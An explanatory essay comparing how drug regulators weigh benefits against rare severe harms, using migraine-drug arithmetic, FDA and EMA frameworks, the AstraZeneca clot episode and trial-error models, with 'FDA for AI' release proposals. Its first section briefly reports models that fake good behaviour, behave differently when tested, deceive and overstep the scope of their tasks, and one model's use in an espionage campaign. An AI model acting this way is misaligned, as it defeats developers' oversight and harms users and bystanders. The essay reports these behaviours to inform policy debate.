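# Weighing large benefits against rare severe harms: release decisions for medicines and AI models

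## What a release decision weighs: medicines and AI models

Benefit-risk assessment is a structured judgement of whether a product's expected benefits justify its expected harms for a stated group of users. Drug regulators make these judgements routinely, because medicines that are strong enough to help can often injure as well. In the difficult cases, the product helps many people and severely harms a few, and the maker knows this before the first sale. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face decisions that look similar, and some scientists, lawyers and politicians have suggested using the methods of medicine to make them.

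A decision-maker can release the product, release it with conditions, delay it, or refuse it. Conditions can limit who uses the product and for what, or require the maker to keep monitoring it for problems. Delay allows time to gather evidence or fix a fault. Refusal is less safe than it looks, because it harms the people the product would have helped, and they rarely learn that they missed anything.

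Any comparison of these options starts with the frequency and severity of a harm. Frequency is how often the harm occurs among the people exposed to it, and severity is how bad it is for a person who suffers it. Expected harm combines the two by multiplying the size of each bad effect by its probability and adding up the results over everyone affected. Expected benefit is the same sum for the good effects.

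Suppose a million people take a new migraine drug for a year. Six in ten gain ten migraine-free days, and one in 50,000 dies of liver failure. The expected benefit is 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 10, or 6 million migraine-free days, and the expected harm is 1,000,000 ÷ 50,000, or 20 deaths. Comparing the two requires a common unit. If each death shortens a life by forty years, 20 deaths amount to about 292,000 days of life lost, and the benefit exceeds the harm if each migraine-free day gained is worth more than about a twentieth of a day of life. Perhaps it is, but somebody has to choose that value. If the drug killed one person in 5,000 instead, each migraine-free day would have to be worth more than about half a day of life.

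### Why medicines need permission

American drug law developed in response to disasters. In 1937 an improperly prepared antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than 100 people, many of them children. Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that basic safety testing would have shown the drug was toxic, but no law required such testing. A year later Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review drugs before they went on sale.

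The case that shaped the present system came two decades later. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness in pregnancy. When the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey knew of reports of neurological side effects in people who had taken it for more than 18 months. She judged the company's evidence inadequate and insisted on more despite dozens of visits from the American licensee. In 1961 reports of severe birth defects began arriving from Europe. Javorsky gives an estimate of at least 10,000 children with severe physical defects, many of them born without arms or legs.

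The company then withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW, so the delay had the same effect as a refusal. Kelsey was worried about nerve damage and had not predicted the birth defects. The drug stayed off the American market because she had the power to withhold permission until the company produced evidence that it did not have.

President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October 1962 (FDA, 2012). The 1938 law already dealt with safety. The amendments also required proof from well-controlled studies that a drug works. Firms had to obtain informed consent from trial participants and report adverse events, which are harmful occurrences after use of a product, whether or not the product caused them.

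A safety disaster led to a rule about effectiveness because, according to the FDA's history of the law, no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. In the migraine example, a drug with no expected benefit would not be worth any expected harm. When the FDA reviewed the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective.

This kind of system is usually called approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator can insist on good tests because it holds a veto, and the results help it use that veto sensibly. Many rules provide only one of these powers. For instance, a 2023 US executive order made AI developers report certain test results to the government but gave no official the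 power to stop a release based on them.

### Frontier models and the harms they can bring

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The best known are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, and the models can then answer questions, write software and use other programs to carry out multi-step tasks. Carpenter and Ezell list four typical features of a frontier system: it is general-purpose, it costs more to develop than earlier systems did, its abilities can be used for harm as well as good, and it poses risks to society as well as to individual users.

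AI models have a much wider range of uses than drugs do, which makes their benefits large but also hard to weigh. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) gives examples from health care alone. A hospital can use AI to support clinical decisions, an insurer to automate the denial of care, a teenager to get advice on mental health, a public health department to detect outbreaks, and a criminal to break into a hospital's network.

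The harms fall into three kinds, which differ in who gets hurt and in whose decision brings the harm about.

*Harm to the user* is the closest equivalent to a medicine's side effects. Westword describes cases from 2024 and 2025 in which teenagers and children used chatbots to explore self-harm, sometimes with fatal results. Plaintiffs have since sued, claiming that the chatbots encouraged suicide. Bad advice can also harm users. The Progressive cites a 2026 study in which a large language model underrated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. That figure comes from one test and is not a rate of injury among real users. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many people ask such questions and how many act on the answers.

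*Misuse by a user against others* harms people who may never have used the product. Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of Chinese state sponsorship had used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets and had succeeded in a small number of cases. When Anthropic tested its Mythos model in 2026, the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. This ability is both a benefit and a risk, because defenders can use it to find flaws to repair and attackers can use it to break in.

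*Unauthorised or deceptive action by the model itself* needs no ill will in any human being. A model at work on a task may take steps that its user never permitted, or conceal what it has done. Research indicates that leading models can fake good behaviour, appearing harmless while they hide conduct their developers would not accept, as Westword reports. OpenAI postponed the launch of one new model after tests in which it tended to deceive and to overstep the scope of its work, a decision that sharpened existing worries about the technology, according to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for Artificial Intelligence: Is It a Workable Idea?*

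The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of harm may do nothing for another. A warning label can help a user who reads it, but it does not protect a hospital hit by a cyberattack. Vetting customers can keep a model away from criminals, but the model can still do something other than what a vetted customer asked.

AI releases have already involved most of the options that a drug regulator has. Anthropic released Mythos with conditions, to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure. Its Claude Fable model became unavailable to the public for some weeks in the summer of 2026 and returned with tighter safeguards. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody outside knew what had made these models too dangerous to release. Supporters of much heavier regulation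 could make the same complaint.

### How the drug comparison entered AI policy

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made the comparison years before ChatGPT was released. *An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016), his blog post for a Yale conference, opens with a minor accident in California on 14 February 2016, when a Google self-driving car struck a bus and Google's engineers were unsure how much responsibility to assign to the car. In a 2017 law review article, Tutt argued that criminal law and tort law (the law under which injured people sue for damages) would be inadequate to deal with the harms of complex algorithms. He proposed that certain classes of new algorithm should need approval from a federal agency modelled on the FDA before being sold or distributed. The analogy fits a self-driving car better than a chatbot, because the car has one job and its crashes are easy to recognise.

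On 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and AI researcher, testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Marcus first asked for "a safety review like we used with the FDA prior to widespread deployment", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He argued that somebody has to look at a product before a company introduces it to a hundred million people. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with authority to recall them. Later in the session he said that a developer seeking a licence should have to show "why the benefits outweigh the harms".

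The most quoted phrase, about an FDA-like regime "balancing risks and benefits", comes from *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), written answers that Marcus sent to senators four weeks later. He also likened the large-scale deployment of a new AI system to a clinical trial. Small research deployments would need little more than registration, but larger ones would need a safety case, meaning the company's reasoned argument that the system is safe enough. Outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards before accepting the case.

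Altman agreed at the hearing that an agency should license the most capable models, and he wanted specific tests before deployment and independent audits. But he also defended what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems while they are still fairly weak, so that people and institutions have time to learn what the systems do and what rules they need. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would not go well. Although both men supported licences, Altman's approach conflicts with the drug model. A drug company does much of its learning on trial volunteers before the first sale, whereas Altman would leave much of it until the public already has the product.

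Carpenter and Ezell identify several licensing proposals from 2023 and 2024, some covering the development of models, some their deployment and some the operation of large data centres. They also observe that the debate had relied mostly on vague metaphors. Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, argued that before the FDA existed, firms that paid for careful testing were at a disadvantage against firms that did not, and that regulation removed this disadvantage.

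Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then made the same comparison on 6 May 2026. He told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which future AI models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Insurance Journal (2026), which reported the remark, noted that it was unclear whether the order would make testing mandatory. Mythos prompted the remark, which Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) described as a change of direction for an administration that had promoted its hands-off approach.

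But the same evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, said in a statement that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). The order that President Trump signed in June did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, and in July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*). Even so, by October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, was calling for an approval system modeled on the FDA's (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

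Marcus and Hassett both invoked the FDA but asked for different standards. Hassett's "proven safe" is close to the standard of 1938, under which a known severe harm is a reason to reject a product. Marcus would require the developer to show that benefits outweigh harms, which is closer to what drug law became after 1962. Under that standard, a product with a known fatal side effect can still pass if its benefits are large enough.

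### Questions the comparison raises

A drug is a particular molecule, which a firm tests for particular uses. It is unclear what the equivalent is for an AI model, since a hospital, a teenager and a criminal hacker can all use the same one. The Progressive holds that different uses require separate risk-benefit analyses. If so, it remains unclear whether anyone approves the model itself or only its uses, and whether an updated version counts as a new product.

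Release decisions also depend on how well harms can be measured. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators generally know where to look for harm, especially in the liver, and have probability models for what they find there. They doubt that the same is true for frontier AI. A trial would have to be very large to reveal a harm that affects one user in a million. It is unclear whether any trial could estimate the probability of an attack that depends on the ingenuity of people outside the trial, or predict the behavior of a model that may act differently when tested.

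A migraine patient who takes a drug bears its risk and also gets the relief. Releasing an AI model can put bystanders at risk too, such as someone whose hospital goes offline, and it is unclear who can accept that risk for them. A regulator can order a drug off the shelves if approving it turns out to be a mistake, but Javorsky asks how anyone would recall bytes. Anyone can download and keep the parameters of a model with open weights, so it is hard to see whom a recall notice would reach.

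Hinton estimates that getting a drug past the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and he says something similar is the minimum for AI. An analyst who spoke to Sky News Arabia replied that a drug takes ten years to get from laboratory to patient, while a model is out of date in six months, and that only the richest companies could afford the wait. Whether to delay a release depends on how much benefit would be lost and how much harm the delay would prevent if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. There is also the question of whether that judgement should be made by the company that profits from release or by a public official who takes the blame if it goes badly.

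## How drug regulators weigh benefit against rare severe harm

The FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on its label. Its current guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), explains how reviewers make that judgement. In 2012, Congress told the agency to adopt a structured framework so that reviewers would treat hard cases consistently, but it did not change the standard for approval.

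### The FDA's framework, row by row

The framework is a table with four main rows: the condition that the drug treats, the treatments already available, the benefit, and the risk together with the means of managing it. Reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. Someone who disagrees with a decision can then tell whether the dispute is about the facts or about what the reviewers made of them. For the imaginary migraine drug of the previous section, with some further details invented, the entries might look like this:

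| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Attacks disable people for days but rarely kill. Nobody knows how many patients improve with age. | The burden is serious but not life-threatening, so only substantial relief could justify a risk of death. |
| Current treatments | Several older drugs help many patients and do not damage the liver. It is unclear how many patients get no relief from them. | The need is greatest among patients whom the older drugs have failed. |
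| Benefit | Six in ten patients gain ten migraine-free days a year. The trials lasted one year and included few people over 65. | The relief matters to patients, but it may not last. |
| Risk and risk management | About one patient in 50,000 dies of liver failure, an estimate that rests on a few cases. No trial has tested whether blood tests would catch the damage early. | Approve only for patients whom the older drugs have failed, with a prominent warning and a further safety study. |

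The FDA decides how much risk to accept based largely on the condition and its current treatments. It is likely to accept less when safer treatments exist, or when healthy people will take the drug for prevention. For a serious disease with no good treatment, it accepts more risk and more uncertainty, including smaller trials when the disease is rare, but the company must still show that the drug works.

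Reviewers look beyond a drug's average benefit, because a drug with a modest average effect may have given a few patients years of extra life. They also consider whether the trial measured something patients care about, and whether the result will hold for people older or sicker than the volunteers.

Besides a harm's frequency and severity, reviewers consider whether it is reversible, whether doctors can predict or detect it in time, how strong the evidence is that the drug caused it, and whether the proposed precautions have worked in a trial. To manage the risk, the FDA can require a warning on the label, further studies, or a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which sets conditions on how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug.

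Reviewers then combine the rows into an overall conclusion. The guidance describes several reasons a drug with a serious risk can still be approved. It may prevent deaths, or help people who do not respond to anything else. A lower dose may keep most of the benefit, or reviewers may find a group of patients for whom the benefits outweigh the risks and approve the drug only for them. It also helps if patients can tell early whether the drug is working. Suppose the four in ten migraine patients who get no relief notice this after a month and stop taking the drug. If the liver risk builds up evenly over the year, deaths per million patients fall from 20 to about 13, and nobody loses any benefit.

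The FDA decides for the intended patients as a whole, so it may refuse a drug that some of them would knowingly choose. This is more likely when most patients would gain little, the harm is irreversible, and nobody can identify in advance the few who would do well on the drug.

The FDA sometimes also considers harm to people other than patients. For opioid painkillers, it counts misuse, addiction and overdose among others who get hold of the pills. This is the closest the framework comes to AI harms in which one person's use injures someone else. The comparison is limited because the FDA has decades of records on opioid misuse, and the pills have much the same effect on everyone who takes them.

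### The European effects table

European law sets a similar test. The authorities must refuse a medicine if its benefit-risk balance is unfavourable or if the company has not adequately shown that it works, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Report of the CHMP working group on benefit-risk assessment models and methods*. The CHMP is the agency's expert committee for assessing human medicines.

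The EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014) explains that the agency's committee first describes the benefits and harms impartially, then judges how much each effect matters and weighs them against each other. Critics had complained that assessments depended on the assessors' personal judgement. The agency began a project in 2008 to find better tools, according to EUPATI's *Benefit-risk evaluation at the time of approval*, a training text for patients.

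One result was the effects table. The agency piloted it, planning to cover at least ten products, and later made it standard practice. In the pilot layout, given in the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014), each row describes one effect, with favourable effects above unfavourable ones. The columns give a short definition, the unit of measurement, the result with the drug, the result with a placebo or comparison treatment, the strength of the evidence, and the source. An assessor can see on one page, say, how many months a cancer drug delays tumour growth and how many patients get severe diarrhoea from it, but the table does not add these effects together.

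Even choosing the rows takes some care, because two rows can count the same patients. Kouroumalis, presenting the agency's experience with the method, showed a table for an arthritis drug with separate rows for sustained remission and sustained low disease activity. Remission occurred in 28.9% of patients on the drug and 15.0% of the comparison group, and low disease activity in 43.8% and 28.6%. Remission requires a lower score on the same scale, so every patient in remission is also counted as having low disease activity. A reader who added the two gains would conclude that the drug helped 29 more patients in every hundred, when the true figure is about 15.

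### Scores, weights and the case for judgement

Multi-criteria decision analysis goes further and puts every effect on a common scale. Analysts choose the effects that matter and set a worst and a best plausible value for each. They score each option on each effect, from 0 for the worst value to 100 for the best. Then they give each effect a weight, which reflects how much it matters to go from its worst value to its best. The total for an option is V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is the option's score on an effect, each w is that effect's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

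For the migraine drug, suppose the benefit scale runs from 0 to 100, where 0 means no extra migraine-free days a year and 100 means an average of ten per patient. The drug provides six, so it scores 60. Suppose the harm scale runs from 20 deaths per 100,000 patients, which scores 0, to no deaths, which scores 100. The drug causes two deaths per 100,000, so it scores 90. Taking nothing scores 0 for benefit and 100 for harm. With equal weights, the drug scores 75 overall and taking nothing scores 50. If the assessors put 90% of the weight on deaths, taking nothing scores higher, with 90 against the drug's 87.

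The answer reverses when deaths get six times the weight of migraine days. This threshold is another form of the previous section's break-even value for a migraine-free day. The method shows how far the weight would have to move before the decision changed, but not what the weight should be.

Another report from the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* describes five meetings in which the agency tried this kind of modelling with assessors. The participants used real assessment reports and worked through eight stages, from stating the problem to considering trade-offs, uncertainty and attitudes to risk. The agency later judged the stages useful even without a numerical model.

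Regulators mostly weigh benefit against harm by judgment rather than by calculating a score. The FDA says that its assessment inevitably involves a "qualitative, subjective judgment" and that a written account is enough in many cases. It accepts additional quantitative analysis when the trade-offs are complex, but does not let the result determine its decision. A score is only as reliable as the data and assumptions behind it, and it cannot make up for a trial that failed to measure the harm properly.

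*Challenging scenarios for structured benefit-risk assessment*, from the European drug safety research project IMI PROTECT, adds that the more difficulties a case presents, the harder it is to get reliable numbers for it. A formal model is therefore least dependable in the cases where people most want one. If everything known about a fatal side effect comes from a handful of patients, a total score of 87 against 90 looks much more precise than it is.

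### The AstraZeneca vaccine and rare clots

The European Union authorised AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, later named Vaxzevria, on 29 January 2021. Doctors then reported an unusual combination of blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Several countries suspended the vaccine from 11 March (Brazete, Aguiar and colleagues, 2021, *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines*). On 7 April the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the vaccine might well be the cause.

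The reaction occurred in about one in 100,000 vaccinated people. Of the 45 cases that Brazete and colleagues reviewed, 44% were fatal, though doctors may have been more likely to publish the worst cases. Covid posed a much greater risk than the reaction for old people and a much smaller one for young people, so an average over all adults was of little use.

Statisticians at the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication in Cambridge compared, by age, the intensive care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks with the clotting cases it would cause. The middle columns below show the figures for the UK's level of infection in March 2021, taken from The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). The last column is calculated from those figures.

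| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented per 100,000 people | Clotting cases caused per 100,000 people | Wait for a clot-free vaccine that would cancel out the clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22 weeks |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 5 weeks |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 10 days |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 4 days |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 2 days |

The vaccine prevented about 70 Covid admissions for each clotting case it caused among people in their sixties, but among people in their twenties it caused slightly more clotting cases than it prevented admissions. The younger group's clot risk was about five times as high, and their benefit was about one-eighteenth as large. They had less reason to take the vaccine mainly because they were less likely to be admitted with Covid.

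These figures also depend on how much virus is circulating. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2025) reproduces the charts for three levels of exposure. Low exposure meant 2 infections per 10,000 people a day, as in March 2021. Medium meant 6, as in February, and high meant 20, as at the peak of the second wave. The clot risk stays the same while the benefit grows with infections. If the benefit grows in proportion, then for people in their twenties the vaccine would have prevented as many admissions as it caused clots at a little under 3 infections per 10,000 a day. It would have prevented about twice as many admissions as it caused clots at the February level, and about seven times as many at the winter peak.

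The EMA made a similar comparison for the whole EU in *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*, published on 23 April. It looked at hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths, and its charts assumed that the vaccine was 80% effective over four months. Here too the benefit rose with age and with the infection rate. The low, medium and high rates were 55, 401 and 886 infections per 100,000 people a month. The British "low" rate works out at about 600 a month, above the European "medium". Some of that gap may come from different ways of counting infections, but the two sets of charts still can't be compared by their labels.

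### Why the advice differed

The EMA concluded that the benefits of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine outweighed the risks for adults of every age. Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the government, judged that the benefits far outweighed the risks for everyone aged 30 or over and for younger people with health conditions that raised their risk from Covid. For healthy adults under 30, JCVI (2021) preferred a different vaccine. Brazete and colleagues report that Germany, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Portugal limited the AstraZeneca vaccine to people above a cutoff age between 50 and 60.

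Much of this disagreement arose because the bodies were deciding different questions. The EMA had to judge whether the AstraZeneca vaccine did more good than harm to an adult who might be exposed to the virus. It left national authorities to decide who should get which vaccine, given their own infection rates and supplies. A government with plenty of the Pfizer vaccine could compare AstraZeneca's vaccine with Pfizer's rather than with no vaccine at all.

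The last column of the table shows how long a person could have waited for the other vaccine before the risk of going unprotected equalled the clot risk. This assumes that a clotting case is as bad as an intensive-care admission, and that the other vaccine protects equally well without causing clots. A healthy 25-year-old could have waited about five months, and a 65-year-old about two days. The right advice for a 35-year-old depended on whether the wait would be longer than about five weeks.

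On 7 May the JCVI raised the age below which it advised an alternative to the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine from 30 to 40, for healthy people who could get one, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *People under 40 years should be offered alternative to Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) reported. At the March level of infection, the AstraZeneca vaccine had prevented more than three admissions for each clotting case among people in their thirties. The committee changed its advice because it could offer many of them something better, though it still held that any of the UK's vaccines was better than none for this group, according to questions and answers that Birmingham City Council (2021) circulated.

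Models published at the time gave similar results. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* compared the deaths the vaccine would prevent in Italy with those it would cause. It found that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks for everyone over 30, although Italy was recommending the vaccine only to people over 60. The French study *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* took account of the other vaccines available. It found a clear advantage for people aged 55 and over, but risks at least as large as the benefits for young adults.

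The decision could differ even between the first and second doses of the same vaccine. Britain kept offering second doses to people of all ages who had already had a first, because the reaction seemed to follow the first dose. Regulators were therefore judging a particular use in a particular group, which the developer of a general-purpose AI model can rarely do.

The available data limit how finely regulators can divide the population by risk. Early reports suggested that women under 60 were at most risk, but in April the EMA lacked the data to compare the sexes. *Balancing Benefits and Harms of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study from Lombardy, found evidence of extra clotting events only in women under 50. It estimated one extra event for every 23,207 women vaccinated, but the plausible range ran from about one in 10,000 to one in 90,000. By September the difference between the sexes looked smaller,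 and the EMA decided to delete the statement about younger women from the product information, according to its *COVID-19 vaccine safety update VAXZEVRIA* (2021).

Governments changed course over this rare harm because some people had little to gain from the AstraZeneca vaccine. For a healthy 25-year-old that spring, even one chance in 100,000 of a life-threatening clot could exceed the benefit. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, causes a dangerous brain infection far more often than the vaccine caused clots, but it remains on sale under strict conditions because it can hold back a disabling disease.

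### Whose values decide

All of these comparisons depend on choices that can look like facts in a chart. The British figures treat a clotting case and an intensive-care admission as equivalent, although the two may differ in the chance of death and in lasting damage. They stop at 16 weeks, but the clot risk comes soon after the injection and the protection may last longer. Over 32 weeks at the same level of infection, the benefit for people in their twenties would be about 1.6 admissions avoided, which would exceed the harm. The figures also leave out the benefit to anyone whom a vaccinated person would otherwise have infected.

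Whether a vaccine's benefits outweigh its harms can depend on which outcome is compared. In an EMA-funded study, *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025) looked back at the vaccine's use across Europe and concluded that the benefits outweighed the clot risk in every age group. For people in their twenties, they counted 39 clotting cases, against about 98 intensive-care admissions and 12 deaths prevented. The admissions prevented outnumber the clotting cases, but the deaths prevented outnumber the deaths from clotting only if fewer than about three in ten of those cases were fatal. For people in their sixties, the benefit is larger on either measure, with 160 clotting cases against nearly 14,000 admissions and over 6,000 deaths prevented.

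There are reasons for caution even with these numbers. The study labels the benefits for each age group as rates per 100,000, but the figures are so large that they make sense only as totals. Added together, they exceed the totals given elsewhere in the paper. The model also leaves out the vaccine's protection of other people, and including it would favour the vaccine.

The objection is that regulators make moral choices and present them as science. The FDA's two columns and the EMA's table partly answer it by separating the evidence from the decision. But officials still decide, and they may feel differently about a risk from people who live with the disease. They may also be more afraid of approving a drug that kills than of refusing one that would have helped. Economists have tried to capture this bias in models that account for the harm from each kind of error.

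Regulators can base the trade-off between relief and risk of death on what patients would accept instead of on an official's judgment. In a typical patient-preference study, researchers show people pairs of imaginary treatments, one with more relief and a higher risk of death, the other with less of both, and ask which they would take. From many such choices, they can estimate the largest risk people would accept for a given benefit. Suppose migraine patients would accept a yearly risk of death of up to one in 20,000 for the relief that a drug provides on average. They would then find the drug acceptable if its yearly risk were one in 50,000, but not if it were one in 5,000.

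The FDA finds studies of patient preferences most useful when a drug's risks are large or uncertain relative to its benefit, when patients disagree about that tradeoff, or when they are likely to weigh it differently from doctors. It wants these studies to use a representative sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Patients' enthusiasm for a drug cannot replace evidence that it works, and the FDA will still refuse a drug it expects to do more harm than good across the whole patient group.

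Preference studies make the value judgement more visible and better informed, but someone still has to decide what to do when patients disagree. If half of them would accept one death in 10,000 and the other half would accept none, the average represents neither group. Approval with a clear warning lets each patient choose, provided that the patient alone bears the risk. Where bystanders share the risk, as with opioids and some AI models, a survey of willing users would leave out many of the people who could be harmed.

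## The arithmetic of expected benefit and rare harm

A short formula covers the migraine drug and many other products. Suppose N people use a product, and each has a probability p_b of a benefit of size B and a probability p_h of a harm of size H. If B and H are in the same unit, the net expected benefit is

N(p_b × B − p_h × H).

This is positive as long as the harm rate p_h stays below a break-even rate of p_b × B / H.

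Suppose migraine patients value ten migraine-free days as much as one extra day of life. Then B is 1 day, p_b is 0.6, and H, a death forty years early, is 14,600 days. The break-even harm rate is 0.6 / 14,600, or about one death per 24,000 patients. The drug kills one in 50,000, which is below the break-even rate, so its net benefit is worth about 0.31 days of life per patient.

This calculation compares the drug with no treatment, but most patients would otherwise take something else, so the net benefit of that alternative has to be subtracted. Suppose an older drug gives the same relief to four patients in ten and harms nobody. Its net benefit is 0.4 days per patient, compared with 0.31 for the new drug. To match the older drug, the new one could cause no more than one death per 73,000 patients, and its death rate is higher than that. It is still worth taking for patients whom the older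 drug has not helped, provided it works as well in them as in everyone else.

The same correction gives the marginal risk of an AI model, meaning the risk that its release adds to a baseline such as competitors' models. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, one more release adds little harm. It may also add little benefit, because honest users can use that model too. An argument for release that corrects only the harm therefore overstates the net benefit.

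Doctors often express these probabilities as numbers of patients. The number needed to treat is how many people must take a treatment for one more of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the difference in success rates with and without the treatment. The arthritis drug in the European table raised the remission rate by about 14 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat about seven people for one extra remission. The number needed to harm is the same calculation for a side effect.

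At Britain's March 2021 infection level, preventing one intensive-care admission among people in their sixties took about 7,100 AstraZeneca vaccinations, and one clotting case occurred per 500,000 vaccinations. Among people in their twenties, preventing one admission took 125,000 vaccinations, and one clotting case occurred per 91,000. A treatment is worthwhile when the number needed to harm divided by the number needed to treat is larger than H / B, the severity of the harm relative to the value of the benefit. For people in their twenties that ratio was about 0.7, so the vaccine was worthwhile only if a clotting case was less than 0.7 times as bad as an admission.

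These numbers are easy to explain to a patient, but they leave out severity. A number needed to harm of 500 looks the same for a rash as for liver failure.

### The costs of approving and rejecting wrongly

So far the probabilities have been known, but a regulator has to infer them from a trial and can err by approving a drug that does not work or rejecting one that does. By convention, trials keep the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance would minimize the expected harm to patients.

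The 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the model. It assumes even odds that a drug works, and that a drug that does not work still has side effects. N is the number of people with the disease and n the number in each arm of the trial. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting an effective one is β. The expected cost is then

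½ × [c₁(αN + n) + c₂N(β + γn)].

The first half of the bracket covers an ineffective drug, whose side effects do c₁ of harm to each person who takes it, whether after a wrong approval or as one of the n volunteers given it in the trial. The second half covers an effective drug. Each patient loses c₂ if the regulator rejects it, and everyone loses a little while a larger trial delays it. With the constant γ at 0.00004, the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per arm does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug. Lowering α raises β unless the trial grows. Minimizing the total harm gives the model's trial size and pass mark.

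Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data on deaths and disability in 2010 to estimate the harm from side effects and the harm from missing an effective drug, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They put the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07 per patient and used that figure for every drug. For the harm from missing an effective drug, they used the severity of the disease given the treatments then available.

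| Disease | Cost of rejecting an effective drug, per patient | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% is much too strict for the first disease and somewhat too lax for the second. A false-positive rate of 27.9% means that 27.9% of the useless drugs tested would be approved. If half of all candidates work and the trial detects nearly all of those, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. A patient who will otherwise die within months may well accept that risk.

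Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation backwards to find what kind of disease would make the conventional trial ideal. Such a disease would have a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and affect about 15,000 to 25,000 Americans. None of the 25 major causes of death in their study is both that rare and that mild.

The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on c₂, though. When a regulator rejects an effective drug, the model counts the full burden of the disease as if the drug were a cure, but the trial is designed to detect a fairly small effect. If the drug removed only a tenth of the burden, c₂ would be about 0.07. The study's closest match for a disease of that severity and rarity is a form of viral pneumonia, with a best rate of 4.5%, which is only slightly above 2.5%. The figure also depends on the assumption that a drug has even odds of working. If only one candidate in five works,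 the weight on wrong rejections falls to a quarter of its previous value.

Regulators have not adopted disease-specific thresholds of this kind. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with a prior estimate of whether a drug works. But the guidance's first approach to setting success criteria is to calibrate them to the conventional false-positive rate. The statistics blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) called this discouraging.

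An AI developer can make the same two mistakes, releasing a dangerous model that passed its tests or holding back a safe one that failed them. But the developer has no data comparable to burden-of-disease data for estimating how much harm each mistake would do. The study also concerns drugs that may not work at all. For a drug that is known to work but occasionally kills, the decision depends on the first formula and its break-even rate.

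### Small rates at very large scale

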